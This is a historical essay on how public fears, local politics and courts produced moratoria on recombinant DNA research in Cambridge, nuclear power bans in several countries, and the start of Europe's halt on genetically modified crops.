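This rule was targeted, but its value depended on the accuracy of the ranking behind it. Science for the People objected that the ranking depended on whether biologists considered an organism "higher" or "lower", and that nobody had measured the risks. If the ranking was wrong, the experiments ranked as safer could be the most dangerous, because they had almost no physical barriers around them.

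### Federal guidelines without a federal law

The National Institutes of Health (NIH) released its guidelines on June 23, 1976. The NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines* explains that they governed research the agency supported. A company that took no federal money could therefore ignore them.

Between 1976 and 1978, Congress debated more than a dozen bills to regulate recombinant DNA research nationally but could not agree on one, according to Leber. One dispute was whether a federal law should override stricter local rules. Harvard lobbied hard for an override, largely because of its trouble with the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA*. Alfred Vellucci, who was mayor when that trouble began, went to Washington to oppose an override, The Harvard Crimson's *Vellucci Will Go to DC* reports. Without a federal law, any binding rules for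 companies had to come from cities and states.

### The Harvard laboratory

The dispute began in February 1976, when Harvard placed a short notice in a local newspaper about a public meeting on plans to "renovate" some laboratory space. Scheffler (2025), in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, notes that the notice did not mention recombinant DNA, and few people came. Harvard wanted a P3 laboratory. Several of its own biologists opposed the plan, including Ruth Hubbard, who asked whether visitors could become infected. On June 8, the *Boston Phoenix*, a weekly newspaper, ran a cover story called "Biohazards at Harvard", and one of Vellucci's secretaries noticed it.

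Vellucci had been fighting Harvard for years. He once proposed paving over Harvard Yard to solve a parking problem, and Scheffler argues that he used such stunts to win concessions from the university. But he also had reasons to take this hazard seriously. His supporters in East Cambridge lived close to factories, and he suspected that his father had died of a disease caught at work. Science for the People warned that the new laboratory's exhaust would blow toward a daycare center.

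The council held hearings on June 23 and July 7. According to a transcript in MIT's *Hypothetical Risk* (1976), Vellucci told the Harvard delegation to "refrain from using the alphabet" because most people in the room were not scientists. He warned that "something could crawl out of the laboratory, such as a Frankenstein", and asked what would happen to waste that went into the sewers. People wanted to know whether the risk was zero. The scientists answered with probabilities, which were poorly received, according to Cambridge Day, a local news outlet.

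Between the hearings, Berg (1976), who had led the 1974 warning, wrote to the mayor that the risks were "largely conjectural" and that the new NIH guidelines were stricter than the evidence required. He called a ban "suppression" and suggested that the city help monitor compliance with the guidelines instead. This was consistent with his earlier warning, since he had always described the risks as unproven. But residents who remembered the warning were now hearing reassurance from the same scientist, who had an obvious interest in continuing the research.

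On July 7, the council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium and a citizens' review board. Vellucci had hoped for a two-year moratorium, according to *From Controversy to Cure*.

### What the moratorium covered

Historians and journalists disagree about how much research the council stopped. Scheffler and Leber write that the moratorium covered all recombinant DNA research. Science for the People reported at the time that it covered only experiments requiring P3 or P4 containment. Time also describes a halt to P3 research that Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) accepted at the council's request.

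The narrower account, in which the moratorium did not cover lower-level experiments, is almost certainly right. Science for the People wanted a moratorium on nearly all recombinant DNA work, and complained that Harvard and MIT were still doing lower-level experiments. When the city manager, James Sullivan, set up the review board in August, he asked it to consider research at the P3 level, according to his letter to the council (Sullivan 1976). *DNA Eventually*, in The Harvard Crimson, reported that a Harvard dean called a further extension moot in January 1977 because the university's P3 laboratories would not be ready until May or June. A halt to all recombinant DNA work would have affected Harvard immediately. The moratorium did affect MIT, which had P3 laboratories ready.

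The accounts also differ on how long the moratorium lasted, but this difference is easier to explain because the moratorium was extended twice. The Harvard Crimson's *Council Extends DNA Experiment Ban* reports that the council added three months to the original three, with the agreement of the university scientists involved. The January extension added 30 days, for a total of seven months.

### How much the 1974 warning mattered

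Bob Neer, a Cambridge resident who later helped write the city's rules for companies, believes the scientists' voluntary pause backfired. He told Cambridge Day that people took it as an admission of guilt. He was recalling events from 50 years earlier, but a remark from the hearings partly supports him. Councillor Saundra Graham said scientists must be deeply divided if politicians had to settle the matter for them. She seems to have been responding more to the scientists' disagreement than to their pause. Nobel laureates were taking opposite sides. Kasperson and colleagues later listed disputes among experts as one thing that amplifies concern.

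The warning alone can't have caused Cambridge's moratorium, because scientists everywhere could read the Berg letter and most cities did nothing. Ann Arbor, Michigan, took up the issue before Cambridge. Eight other cities and two states eventually passed their own laws, according to Cambridge Day. But Boston and Somerville, which border Cambridge, had no rules until companies wanted to move in. Cambridge had a proposed laboratory, professors who publicly opposed it, organized activists, and a mayor who enjoyed confronting Harvard.

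The warning was probably necessary for the dispute, though, because without it there would have been no P3 category, and Harvard would have had no reason to build the special laboratory its neighbors objected to.

Cambridge is also a poor guide to what usually happens. Leber argues that historians and activists have made the dispute seem bigger than it was, partly because it is so well documented. The historian Charles Weiner collected recordings and interviews at MIT during the dispute, and later writers relied on them. One of those writers, Sheldon Krimsky, had served on the review board.

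### The review board and the 1977 ordinance

Sullivan kept research biologists off the board. He thought it would be very hard to find knowledgeable scientists without fixed views, and that scientists with a stake in the experiments should not control them. The nine members he named included a physician, a nurse, a structural engineer, a former mayor and a nun who worked for a hospital. They heard from both sides for several months.

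The board recommended letting the research continue under the NIH guidelines, with extra safeguards. Vellucci still wanted to ban it completely. Dalton reports in *City Council Approves DNA Research* that his amendment failed on February 7, 1977, and that he then joined a unanimous vote for the board's version. Councillor Barbara Ackermann said that if scientists couldn't do the work in laboratories, they would do it "in their basements in Belmont", a nearby town.

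The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) made the NIH guidelines binding on everyone in the city, whoever paid for the research. Its main additions were:

- Laboratories had to write safety manuals, train all their staff, and report unusual illnesses among people doing the research.
- Laboratories had to try to detect whether the bacteria were surviving in workers' bodies, including in their intestines.
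- All P3 experiments had to use bacteria of at least the EK2 grade.
- Nobody could do experiments that the NIH considered more hazardous than those requiring P3 plus EK2. This ruled out P4 work, and also P3 work that required even weaker bacteria.
- A new Cambridge Biohazards Committee would review proposals and inspect laboratories. Violators faced fines of $200 a day, and the city could close their facilities.

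These additions hindered some research. David Baltimore, a Nobel laureate at MIT, complained that the ordinance prohibited research he wanted to do that the NIH allowed. Scheffler also describes Harvard biologists borrowing bench space at MIT and elsewhere while they waited for their laboratory. They never used it for P3 experiments, because by the time it was ready the NIH had relaxed its guidelines and Mark Ptashne, the biologist behind the project, could do his work in an ordinary laboratory.

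Cambridge Day reports no known public health crisis from recombinant DNA research anywhere since then, so most of the work that the city stopped was probably harmless. That alone doesn't make the ordinance overbroad, because in 1977 nobody could reliably tell which of the higher-risk experiments were safe, and the council had left most research alone. The ordinance also incorporated any later changes to the NIH guidelines, although the city's committee had to approve experiments that the NIH moved to a lower level. The extra EK2 requirement is harder to defend, since the NIH had already considered those experiments and thought less protection was enough.

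### What the scientists' proposal left open

Cambridge's moratorium, Sullivan's instructions to the board and the ordinance all used the containment levels from the Asilomar scheme. Worried councillors who didn't want Vellucci's complete ban could restrict the upper levels without inventing their own classification. This borrowing is the clearest effect of the scientists' warning on the law, and it made the law narrower.

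But the scientists had dealt with laboratory safety, mostly in research like their own. They had not said what part local residents should play in the decision, although Science for the People had sent the Asilomar meeting an open letter asking for public participation. The scientists also had not settled what should happen when companies grew the bacteria in large tanks, even though Stanford had applied for a patent on the basic technique before the meeting. Critics also objected that Asilomar ignored the ethics of altering living things. The Cambridge board considered such "philosophical issues" outside its remit.

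### The Genetics Institute in Somerville and Boston

In late 1980, the Genetics Institute, a company that Ptashne had founded, planned a laboratory in a former silversmith's works in Somerville. The city had no recombinant DNA ordinance because no university there did such research.

The company tried to reassure the city by saying that the early fears had been illusory and blaming them on "left wing radicals" and politicians looking for publicity. Ptashne said he was willing to swallow anything the laboratory made. About 200 residents came to a meeting in January 1981 and were not persuaded. If the technique had frightened scientists five years earlier, an alderman asked, "how do you think it feels to people in Somerville?"

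The company had blamed the fears on radicals and politicians, leaving out Berg and the other scientists who had raised the alarm. It could have said instead that those scientists had since learned more and lowered their estimates of the risk. Somerville's aldermen would not issue a permit and seemed ready to consider banning the research. The Genetics Institute gave up on the site that month, well before the aldermen approved an ordinance in October.

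The company turned next to Boston, where it wanted to rent space from a hospital beside the Mission Hill neighborhood. Residents there were already distrustful after years of fighting a diesel power plant for the area's hospitals and laboratories, and a flyer asked whether DNA research would be "More of the Same". They wanted the city to monitor laboratory sewers and to keep companies from working until they fully complied with a new ordinance. After heavy lobbying by Boston's medical researchers, the city adopted rules much like those in Cambridge. The company opened its Boston laboratory but had no room there for manufacturing, and it moved to Cambridge in 1982.

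### Why Biogen preferred strict rules

Biogen, founded in Geneva in 1978 by scientists including several from Harvard and MIT, had reached Cambridge first. One of its investors had warned that the city's biohazards committee would limit its work, but in internal documents that Scheffler quotes, the company's American advisers insisted on being close to Harvard or MIT. Biogen's finance chief found no suitable site in Somerville, and officials in nearby Malden had raised concerns. He acknowledged that Cambridge's rules were stricter than those elsewhere in the country, but he preferred the city because the battle there had already "been fought".

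A company can have good financial reasons to build in a city with strict rules rather than a town with none. Suppose, as a hypothetical, that a laboratory costs $10 million to build and that complying with the city's rules adds $1 million. The town has no compliance costs, but there is a 20% chance that its council will shut the laboratory down after it is built. The expected loss is $2 million, so the city is cheaper. The town is cheaper only if the chance of a shutdown is below 10%.

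Cambridge's rules were less settled than Biogen thought. By the spring of 1979, the biohazards committee had lost so many members that it could hardly function. Biogen's letter asking about moving in led to the discovery that the council had accidentally repealed the rules in 1978. The company helped the city write a new ordinance rather than take advantage of the gap. It accepted inspections, health monitoring and fees, but objected to annual public reviews of its permit because the city could then withdraw the permit in any year. The council settled on an annual inspection and passed the ordinance 8–1 in April 1981, with Vellucci opposed. The ordinance created a separate process for large-scale work, which the 1977 rules had not addressed.

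An accident tested this arrangement on June 4, 1982, when a Biogen technician poured five gallons of engineered *E. coli* down a sink. The company's president ended up taking water samples from sewer drains. At the time, Biogen was seeking permission for a pilot plant that would grow bacteria at 100 times the scale the city allowed. The accident could have triggered a ban, but the plant opened a year later, and Vellucci came to the ceremony and joked about the taxes Biogen would pay. A state limit on property taxes had given cities a strong reason to want new businesses, so the rules may only partly explain why the accident didn't lead to a ban.

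Scheffler concludes that companies around Boston came to see local regulation as an advantage. There is good evidence that they valued certainty, but it doesn't show that strict rules attracted them. Biogen wanted to be near Harvard and MIT anyway. In California, where firms had more choice, Genentech went to South San Francisco partly to avoid demands for regulation. Cetus put its recombinant DNA laboratories in Emeryville, and when the city passed its own rules, Cetus stayed and hoped nobody would enforce them.

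Around Boston, though, the Cambridge model spread long after most people had stopped worrying. Banks and landlords asked Cambridge's biohazards committee for proof that companies had its approval. An industry association encouraged other towns to adopt similar ordinances, and by 2024 ninety communities in the area had rules on recombinant DNA.

### West Germany and the remaking of humans

In West Germany, people argued more about what genetics might do to human beings than about what might escape from a laboratory. In *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks*, Brandt (2025) traces this argument to the 1960s, well before Asilomar, and finds that it began with scientists' hopes for the technology.

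At conferences such as *Man and His Future*, held in London in 1962, prominent biologists discussed how their science might change humanity. The American geneticist Hermann Muller, a Nobel laureate and lifelong supporter of eugenics, wanted a sperm bank for eminent men. In 1959 he had also suggested that cloning could one day multiply people as capable as Einstein or Lincoln, with the best of them returning "age after age". He thought these proposals would benefit society, but many German philosophers, sociologists and biologists saw them as a continuation of Nazi eugenics.

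By the 1980s, environmental, feminist and antinuclear groups had taken up genetic engineering, and the public debate mixed work on bacteria with cloning, embryo research and in vitro fertilization. Molecular biologists complained that these were separate subjects and that talk of redesigned humans was speculation. Brandt notes the irony that members of the public were repeating what scientists had said twenty years earlier. Rainer Flöhl, the only German journalist at Asilomar, wrote in 1985 that genetic engineering was threatening the essence of the human being as never before, a fear that better containment could not address.

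Brandt's history helps explain why the German debate was so intense, but it doesn't establish that these fears produced the country's laws. The best-known project to be halted had nothing to do with altering people. Hoechst, a chemical company in Frankfurt, wanted to make human insulin with engineered *E. coli*. In November 1989, an administrative court in the state of Hesse stopped the project, ruling that nobody could operate such a plant until parliament had expressly authorized the technology. Without such a law, every plant of this kind was in effect banned, however safe it was.

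Parliament passed the Genetic Engineering Act in 1990 and dealt with embryo research in a separate law. The act allowed genetic engineering subject to permits and notifications, with four safety levels much like the American P1 to P4. Hoechst did not start producing insulin at the plant until 1998.

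## How accidents, dissenting engineers and referendums stopped nuclear plants

Nuclear companies mostly told people that their plants were safe, whereas the scientists who developed recombinant DNA were the first to warn about it. The warnings about nuclear power came from scientists outside the industry and from a few engineers who left it. Several countries banned nuclear power anyway, so its history is a useful test of the idea that developers provoke bans by admitting to risks.

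### Three engineers and Proposition 15

In early 1976, three managers in General Electric's nuclear division in San Jose, California, resigned together. Gregory Minor had designed safety and control systems, Richard Hubbard had designed control rooms, and Dale Bridenbaugh had led an industry group that reviewed devices for containing radiation. Minor wrote that reactors and nuclear weapons endangered all life on Earth. According to Time's *The San Jose Three*, a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama had convinced him that some safety systems were inadequate.

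This was the kind of resignation "in conscience" that Kasperson and colleagues later described as especially persuasive, but it was also a campaign event. The men planned the announcement with James Burch, who ran an antinuclear citizens' group and, like them, belonged to the Creative Initiative Foundation. Time reported that nobody doubted their sincerity, though they offered no new arguments. Bridenbaugh admitted that the foundation's discussions might have "sensitized" them to the hazards. Agreement among three people is weaker evidence when they reached their view together, even if all of them gave up good jobs over it.

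General Electric replied that the men had never raised any broad concern with management and that hundreds of people in the industry believed reactors could run safely.

The engineers had quit to campaign for Proposition 15, a measure on California's June ballot. Environmental Law Reporter's *Fallout from the California Nuclear Initiative* (1976) describes its two main conditions. The federal government would have to lift its $560 million limit on liability for a nuclear accident, and two-thirds of the state legislature would have to find that safety systems worked and waste could be stored safely. If neither condition was met, construction of new plants would stop in 1979, existing plants would have to cut their output, and California would have no nuclear power by June 1987.

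Supporters called this a safety rule, and opponents called it a disguised moratorium. The opponents had a point, because Congress had renewed the liability limit by a large majority only six months earlier. But the limit was also awkward for them, because supporters asked why the industry needed protection from the cost of an accident if the risk of one was tiny.

Opponents of Proposition 15 argued that nuclear power had never killed anyone and that its safety was too technical for voters or their representatives to judge. They had $7 million to spend, while supporters had $1 million. A federal energy agency also sent nearly 80,000 pronuclear pamphlets to California that April. On June 8, voters rejected the measure by two to one. Pacific Gas and Electric, a utility with a stake in the result, concluded in *California's Proposition 15* that voters had found the measure too drastic.

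### A condition that utilities could not meet

Six days before the vote, the legislature had passed three bills as a milder alternative to Proposition 15. They exempted existing plants, and one only ordered a study of building reactors underground. Another barred new plants until the state's Energy Commission found that the federal government had approved "a demonstrated technology or means for the disposal of high-level nuclear waste". The third made new plants depend on a similar finding about reprocessing used fuel. Environmental Law Reporter suggested that the bills may have persuaded undecided voters that Proposition 15 was premature, but added that the bills themselves could halt new plants altogether.

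In 1987, Congress chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada as the only candidate for a permanent waste site, but Nevada fought the plan and the federal government abandoned it in 2010. No permanent site for used fuel from American power plants has opened. A utility could design a much safer reactor and still be unable to build it in California, because only the federal government could meet the state's condition on waste disposal.

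The option value of waiting is also a weak argument for the moratorium, because stopping new plants in one state did little to make the federal government find a waste site.

The 1976 legislation also included a narrower rule that let the commission approve a plant only after finding that there would be enough temporary storage for that plant's used fuel. This rule directly addressed the risk that reactors would run out of storage space and have to close. It did not address permanent disposal, a problem that was the same for every plant. Whether the moratorium was overbroad therefore depends on which problem it was meant to solve.

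### Why the ban was legal and a narrower safety rule was not

Two utilities challenged the law in 1978. Under federal law, the federal government regulates reactor safety, while states decide whether they need new power plants and which kinds are worth the money. A federal trial court struck down both the moratorium and the rule on temporary storage, but an appeals court reinstated the moratorium.

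In *Pacific Gas & Electric Co. v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously upheld California's moratorium on new nuclear plants. The Court wrote that a state moratorium based on safety would be invalid, but it accepted California's explanation that the purpose was economic. The state's concern was that, without a disposal method, waste might pile up, force reactors to close and leave customers paying for plants that produced nothing. The opinion cited a sworn statement by Bridenbaugh, one of the three engineers, on the danger that reactors would run out of storage.

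The ruling surprised many observers, according to Environmental Law Reporter (1983). One reason to doubt the economic explanation is that the legislature had passed the law as an alternative to Proposition 15, which was openly about safety. *PG&E and Silkwood*, a law journal article, says the moratorium was "ostensibly" based on economics. The justices declined to investigate the legislature's motives, partly because legislators who vote for the same bill may have different ones.

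California's law was broad partly because federal law prohibited states from setting more targeted rules. Minnesota had tried to set stricter limits than the federal government on the radioactive waste that a nuclear plant could discharge, and the courts had struck them down. A state worried about reactors therefore could not require better cooling systems or lower emissions, but it could refuse to allow new reactors.

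### Austria's finished plant

Austria banned nuclear power before any of the three famous reactor accidents. By 1978 it had built a plant at Zwentendorf, on the Danube, but had not started it. The conservative People's Party had withdrawn its support for the plant in 1977, according to the House of Austrian History's *Preventing the Nuclear Power Plant*, and the youth wing of the governing Social Democrats proposed a referendum. The government agreed because it expected to win, says Naturschutzbund, an Austrian conservation group.

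Chancellor Bruno Kreisky then hinted that he might resign if he lost. This gave his opponents a reason to vote against the plant whatever they thought of reactors, and People's Party members campaigned harder, as the House of Austrian History recounts. On November 5, 50.47% voted against opening the plant. The margin was about 30,000 votes out of 3.2 million, so Kreisky's hint could easily have decided the result.

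Parliament unanimously passed a law against nuclear power that December. According to Nonument's *Nuclear Power Plant Zwentendorf*, the law bans building a plant without first consulting the public, so it is a moratorium that another referendum could end. The owners started selling the fuel and equipment in 1985. Building, maintaining and liquidating the plant cost 14 billion schillings, or about €1 billion, according to the Zwentendorf nuclear power plant's *after the referendum*.

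Two large parties in Austria took opposite sides on nuclear power, but the anti-nuclear movement had no accident at home to cite and no prominent warning from the developer.

### The same accidents in different countries

Three later accidents each alarmed people in many countries at once. In March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, though little radiation escaped. In April 1986, a reactor at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine exploded and spread radioactive material across Europe. In March 2011, a tsunami cut the power to the cooling systems at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan, and three reactors melted down.

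If accidents were enough to cause bans, similarly exposed countries should have reacted similarly. Koopmans and Duyvendak tested a version of this idea in *The Political Construction of the Nuclear Energy Issue* by counting newspaper reports of antinuclear protests before and after Chernobyl. Protests surged in West Germany, rose only slightly in France and Switzerland (although many more people took part in the Swiss ones), and did not rise in the Netherlands.

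Radiation levels don't explain this, because they varied more within countries than between them, and nobody could measure them reliably in the first weeks. On the German side of a bridge over the Rhine, officials kept children off the grass and farmers left their lettuces in the ground, while officials on the French side declared very similar lettuces harmless.

In West Germany, a campaign against a nuclear reprocessing plant in Bavaria had drawn 80,000 people to a demonstration less than a month before the Chernobyl accident. The main opposition party had come out against the plant, and state and local governments contradicted federal reassurances about the accident by closing playgrounds and banning fresh vegetables. French protesters had no major party on their side. The Dutch government, which faced an election, quickly postponed its decision on two new plants. Only a few dozen people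 came to the Dutch rallies that followed, so the temporary delay may have made a broader ban less likely.

The votes below show how differently governments put the question to the public.

| Vote | Proposal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| California, June 1976 | Conditions that could close all nuclear plants | About two-thirds against |
| Austria, November 1978 | Open the finished Zwentendorf plant | 50.47% against |
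| Sweden, March 1980 | Three ways to phase out nuclear power | 18.9%, 39.1% and 38.7% |
| Italy, November 1987 | Repeal three laws that helped the industry | 80.6%, 79.7% and 71.9% in favor |
| Switzerland, September 1990 | Ten-year moratorium on new plants | About 55% in favor |
| Switzerland, September 1990 | Phase out existing plants | About 53% against |
| Italy, June 2011 | Repeal the law allowing new plants | About 94% in favor |
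| Switzerland, May 2017 | Energy law that included a ban on new plants | 58.2% in favor |

Sweden called its referendum after Three Mile Island, but no option on the ballot would have kept nuclear power permanently. The first two options let the country finish and use 12 reactors before phasing them out, and the second also called for public ownership. The third would have closed the six operating reactors within ten years. Parliament set a 2010 deadline for the phase-out, but Sweden didn't close its first large reactor until 1999 and missed the deadline.

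A year and a half after Chernobyl, Italians voted on three referendum questions about nuclear power, none of which mentioned a ban. The questions covered the government's power to choose sites for plants when local authorities would not, payments to towns that accepted plants, and the state utility's investments abroad. The government treated the result as a rejection of nuclear power, and Italy closed its last reactors in 1990. A later government passed a law to bring nuclear power back, but Italians rejected it in a referendum three months after Fukushima.

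Germany's exit from nuclear power began before the 2011 Fukushima accident. The Green Party, which had grown partly out of the antinuclear movement, entered the federal government in 1998. A 2002 law banned new plants and gave each existing reactor a fixed amount of electricity to produce before closing. In 2010, Angela Merkel's government extended the reactors' lives by an average of 12 years. It reversed itself within days of Fukushima, two weeks before a state election in Baden-Württemberg that put a Green premier in office. Parliament voted 513–79 that June to close every reactor by the end of 2022. The government kept the last three running until April 15, 2023, because of an energy crisis.

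France built 58 reactors of the type it still runs between the 1970s and the 1990s, and connected another, at Flamanville, to the grid in December 2024. Its only comparable retreat was a 2015 law that aimed to cut nuclear power's share of electricity to 50%, a target parliament dropped in 2023.

### Open and closed political systems

The best-known explanation for such differences is political scientist Herbert Kitschelt's *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest* (1986). It compares France, Sweden, West Germany and the United States by how easily outsiders could get their demands into politics and how well each government could carry out its decisions.

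He classed Sweden as open and able to act, and expected its movement to change policy. He classed France as closed and able to act, and expected protesters there to achieve little. The United States was open and West Germany closed, but both governments had trouble carrying out decisions, partly because states and courts could obstruct them. He expected opponents in both countries to slow nuclear power even when they could not change official policy.

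Koopmans and Duyvendak's figures for France and Germany fit this well. In 1974, France planned to get 68% of its electricity from nuclear power, and by 1988 it was getting 70%. West Germany planned 47% and reached 34%. Sweden fits less well, because its politicians took up the movement's demand for a phaseout but also completed all 12 reactors.

Kitschelt points out that Sweden and West Germany also had weak energy industries but could not copy France. This counts against the simpler explanation that countries with weak energy industries protected nuclear power because they needed it more.

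Four countries are too few to settle the question. Kolb, in *Explaining the Political Outcomes of Social Movements*, tested the idea on 18 countries using events before Chernobyl. He measured the share of intended reactors that each country had not built or had closed, excluding those closed for purely technical or economic reasons. He rated each country's openness on six features, including federalism, referendums, judicial review and the number of parties.

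Across all 18 countries, openness did not correlate significantly with how much of its nuclear program a country lost. Denmark, Ireland, Luxembourg and Norway had fairly closed systems but dropped nuclear power before building any plants. When Kolb removed these four, the correlation became significant. He reasons that a government with no plants can drop the idea because it has little money to lose, but one that has already invested will give up only if opponents can obstruct it.

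This explanation is plausible, but Kolb arrived at it after seeing which countries didn't fit. It also doesn't account for Austria, which had a fairly closed system and gave up a finished plant.

The strongest correlation was with conflict between and within political parties, and it held with or without those four countries. The strength of the protest movement had no significant correlation. This fits Austria, where the People's Party changed sides, and France, where no major party did. But parties may turn against nuclear power because they see that its opponents are winning, in which case the conflict is partly a result of the movement's success.

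Public opinion raises the same problem. In France, opponents of nuclear power led by 2 percentage points in 1978, but supporters led by 3 points in 1987. In Italy, supporters led by 24 points in 1978 and opponents by 46 points in 1987. Koopmans and Duyvendak argue that people came to accept nuclear power where they had no chance of stopping it, and that opposition grew where the anti-nuclear movement was winning. The French figures support this, but Italy's shift is weaker evidence, since Chernobyl happened between the two surveys and the country's last reactors closed only after the second.

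Kitschelt's theory relies on political systems, which change slowly, so it can help explain why Sweden and France differed, but not why Merkel extended the life of Germany's reactors in 2010 and reversed that decision in 2011.

### How opponents found new venues

In *The Politics of Disequilibrium* (1991), the proposal for their book *Agendas and Instability in American Politics*, Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones set out to explain sudden change. They argue that industries gain power during a wave of enthusiasm, when a small group of friendly officials takes charge of policy. In 1955, Americans believed that nuclear electricity would be "too cheap to meter". Two decades later, they thought it was dangerous and somehow devious.

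The group friendly to nuclear power consisted of the electric utilities, the Atomic Energy Commission and a joint committee of Congress. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) describes how new citizens' groups and ambitious politicians broke up this alliance in the 1970s. According to Baumgartner and Jones, a change in how people see an issue can bring in new decision-making bodies, each of which may see it differently. These bodies can then quickly change policy that has hardly moved for decades.

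California fits this account closely. Opponents of nuclear power lost badly with voters but got much of what they wanted from the legislature. They then lost in the trial court and won on appeal. They needed to win in only one venue with the power to stop new plants, while the utilities had to defeat them in every one. Oregon voters rejected a measure like Proposition 15 in 1976, but in 1980, after Three Mile Island, they approved one that required both a federal waste site and a statewide vote before any new plant.

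French opponents had fewer ways to challenge nuclear projects. The Socialist government elected in 1981 allowed local referendums on them, but regional bodies could overrule the results, as Kitschelt notes.

Opponents didn't always choose the venue, though. The Austrian government called its referendum intending to win, and Sweden's pronuclear Social Democrats accepted one partly to keep the issue out of the 1979 election. The theory also doesn't predict which side a venue will favor. It can describe nearly any reversal after the fact, so these cases illustrate it more than they test it.

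Neither theory gives developers' warnings much of a role. The three engineers who quit their jobs to support the measure attracted attention, but the measure failed. The legislature's alternative relied mainly on the waste problem, which the industry could not deny because used fuel was filling its storage pools.

### The American slowdown

The United States never banned nuclear power nationally, but its nuclear industry nearly stopped growing. In 1973, the Atomic Energy Commission predicted that nuclear power would supply 55.8% of the country's electricity by 2000. The share has been about 20% since the late 1980s, according to AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, which attributes the slowdown to regulations that steadily tightened until new plants were uneconomical.

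The essay opens with the claim that no new plants "would be built" between 1978 and 2023, which it qualifies in a footnote as not quite fair. Construction of one reactor, Watts Bar 2 in Tennessee, began in 1973 and finished in 2016. Apart from a short pause in licensing after Three Mile Island, the slowdown was not a de facto moratorium, since regulators kept licensing reactors in the 1980s.

The slowdown in reactor orders began before that accident. Utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973 but only four in 1975. Electricity demand was growing more slowly than they had expected, and high interest rates made plants that took a decade to build very expensive.

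Opponents still contributed to the cost. They challenged 73% of the license applications filed between 1970 and 1972, according to *Competitive Nuclear Energy Investment* from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank that favors nuclear power. In *Essays on the Economics of Licensing Nuclear Power Plants*, Cohen (1979) studied plants licensed between 1967 and 1978 and found that public participation had a major effect on licensing and costs. She attributes this to regulators being unable to settle how much risk was acceptable, which let opponents raise the question again at each plant.

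Delay can make a nuclear plant much more expensive even if no court rules against it. Kitschelt found no case in the United States or West Germany in which an appeals court had permanently revoked a nuclear license. But suppose a utility has borrowed $1 billion at 10% interest and a dispute delays the plant's opening by five years. The debt grows to $1.61 billion (1.1⁵ ≈ 1.61) before the plant sells any electricity.

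Researchers still disagree about how much of the rise in costs came from regulation. Pielke's *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* identifies seven factors in the literature that help explain why nuclear plants cost so much more to build than gas plants, including the long federal licensing process, which applicants have to pay for. Tighter rules and a ban can both leave a country without new reactors, but a company can still build under tight rules if electricity prices rise enough or its costs fall.

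### Deaths and emissions from closing plants

Closing a reactor removes a small chance of a disaster, but other plants may then burn more coal, and the air pollution kills people every year. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (2022), Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha trained a model on hourly data to predict what each German power plant would have produced if the reactors had stayed open. They found that coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost electricity, and that the phase-out cost €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly through deaths from air pollution. An earlier version of the study estimated about 1,100 of these deaths a year.

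Pushker Kharecha and Makiko Sato (2019) estimate that Germany and Japan could have prevented about 28,000 deaths and 2.4 billion tons of carbon dioxide emissions between 2011 and 2017 if they had kept their reactors and cut fossil fuels after Fukushima. Japan shut its reactors down for inspections and was slow to let them restart, so its share of these deaths and emissions did not result from a permanent ban.

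Both estimates depend on what would have happened otherwise. In an earlier study, Kharecha and a colleague estimated how many lives nuclear power had saved. Benjamin Sovacool and colleagues objected that the study compared reactors only with fossil fuels, when the same money could have gone to renewables and efficiency. Supporters of the German exit similarly say it helped wind and solar power grow.

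An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose that closing reactors removes 50 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, that coal replaces 60% of it, and that coal kills 20 people per terawatt-hour. The closures then cause 600 deaths a year:

50 × 0.6 × 20 = 600

If, without the exit, the country would have built fewer wind farms and burned half of that coal anyway, the figure is 300. The objection can lower the estimate, but the estimate falls to zero only if the exit led to enough additional clean power to replace the reactors completely. That is a lot to assume for reactors that already run well. It is more plausible for unbuilt plants, so a ban on new plants may do much less harm than closing old ones.

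### Repeals

Governments have since reversed or weakened many of these laws, particularly after Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 made gas scarce and expensive in Europe. Sweden, which had allowed utilities to replace old reactors since 2010, removed its limits on the number and location of reactors in 2024. Belgium's parliament voted 102–8 in May 2025 to repeal a 2003 law that would have closed all the country's reactors. That August, the Swiss government asked parliament to lift the ban voters had approved in 2017. Italy's government has approved a draft law to allow new plants.

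American states have moved the same way. Wisconsin, Kentucky, Montana and West Virginia repealed their restrictions between 2016 and 2022, and Illinois ended its moratorium on large reactors in January 2026. In 2022, California let its last nuclear plant, Diablo Canyon, stay open until 2030, but kept the 1976 moratorium on new ones.

A referendum's rules can decide its outcome, as they did in Taiwan. Taiwan closed its last reactor in May 2025, and three months later about 74% of referendum voters supported restarting it. The proposal failed because turnout was too low for those supporters to make up the required quarter of all eligible voters.

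Repealing a ban is much easier than replacing the plants it closed. Belgium could keep reactors that were still running, but Germany had begun dismantling its own, and in October 2025 crews blew up the cooling towers at Gundremmingen in Bavaria.

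## How denied risks and lost trust led Europe to halt genetically modified crops

The companies that developed genetically modified crops told Europeans the crops were safe, much as nuclear companies had done with reactors. The European Union (EU) still approved no new ones from late 1998 until May 2004. The companies had not warned the public of any danger, so a company's warning can't have caused the halt. Campaigners and a few scientists did warn the public, and the effect of their warnings is harder to judge.

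A genetically modified (GM) crop usually carries a gene that scientists have moved from another organism. Some early GM crops, such as Monsanto's Roundup Ready soybeans, survive a herbicide that kills the weeds around them. Others, known as Bt crops, produce an insecticide that occurs naturally in a bacterium.

### What Monsanto asked of American regulators

Monsanto, an American chemical company that moved into biotechnology, wanted the US government to regulate its crops, according to *Biotech Scare Is Industry's Fault*, a 1998 *Wall Street Journal* op-ed by Henry Miller, a former Food and Drug Administration (FDA) official. Miller claimed that in the early 1980s Monsanto led a few large companies in asking the Reagan administration for stricter rules, mainly from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA).

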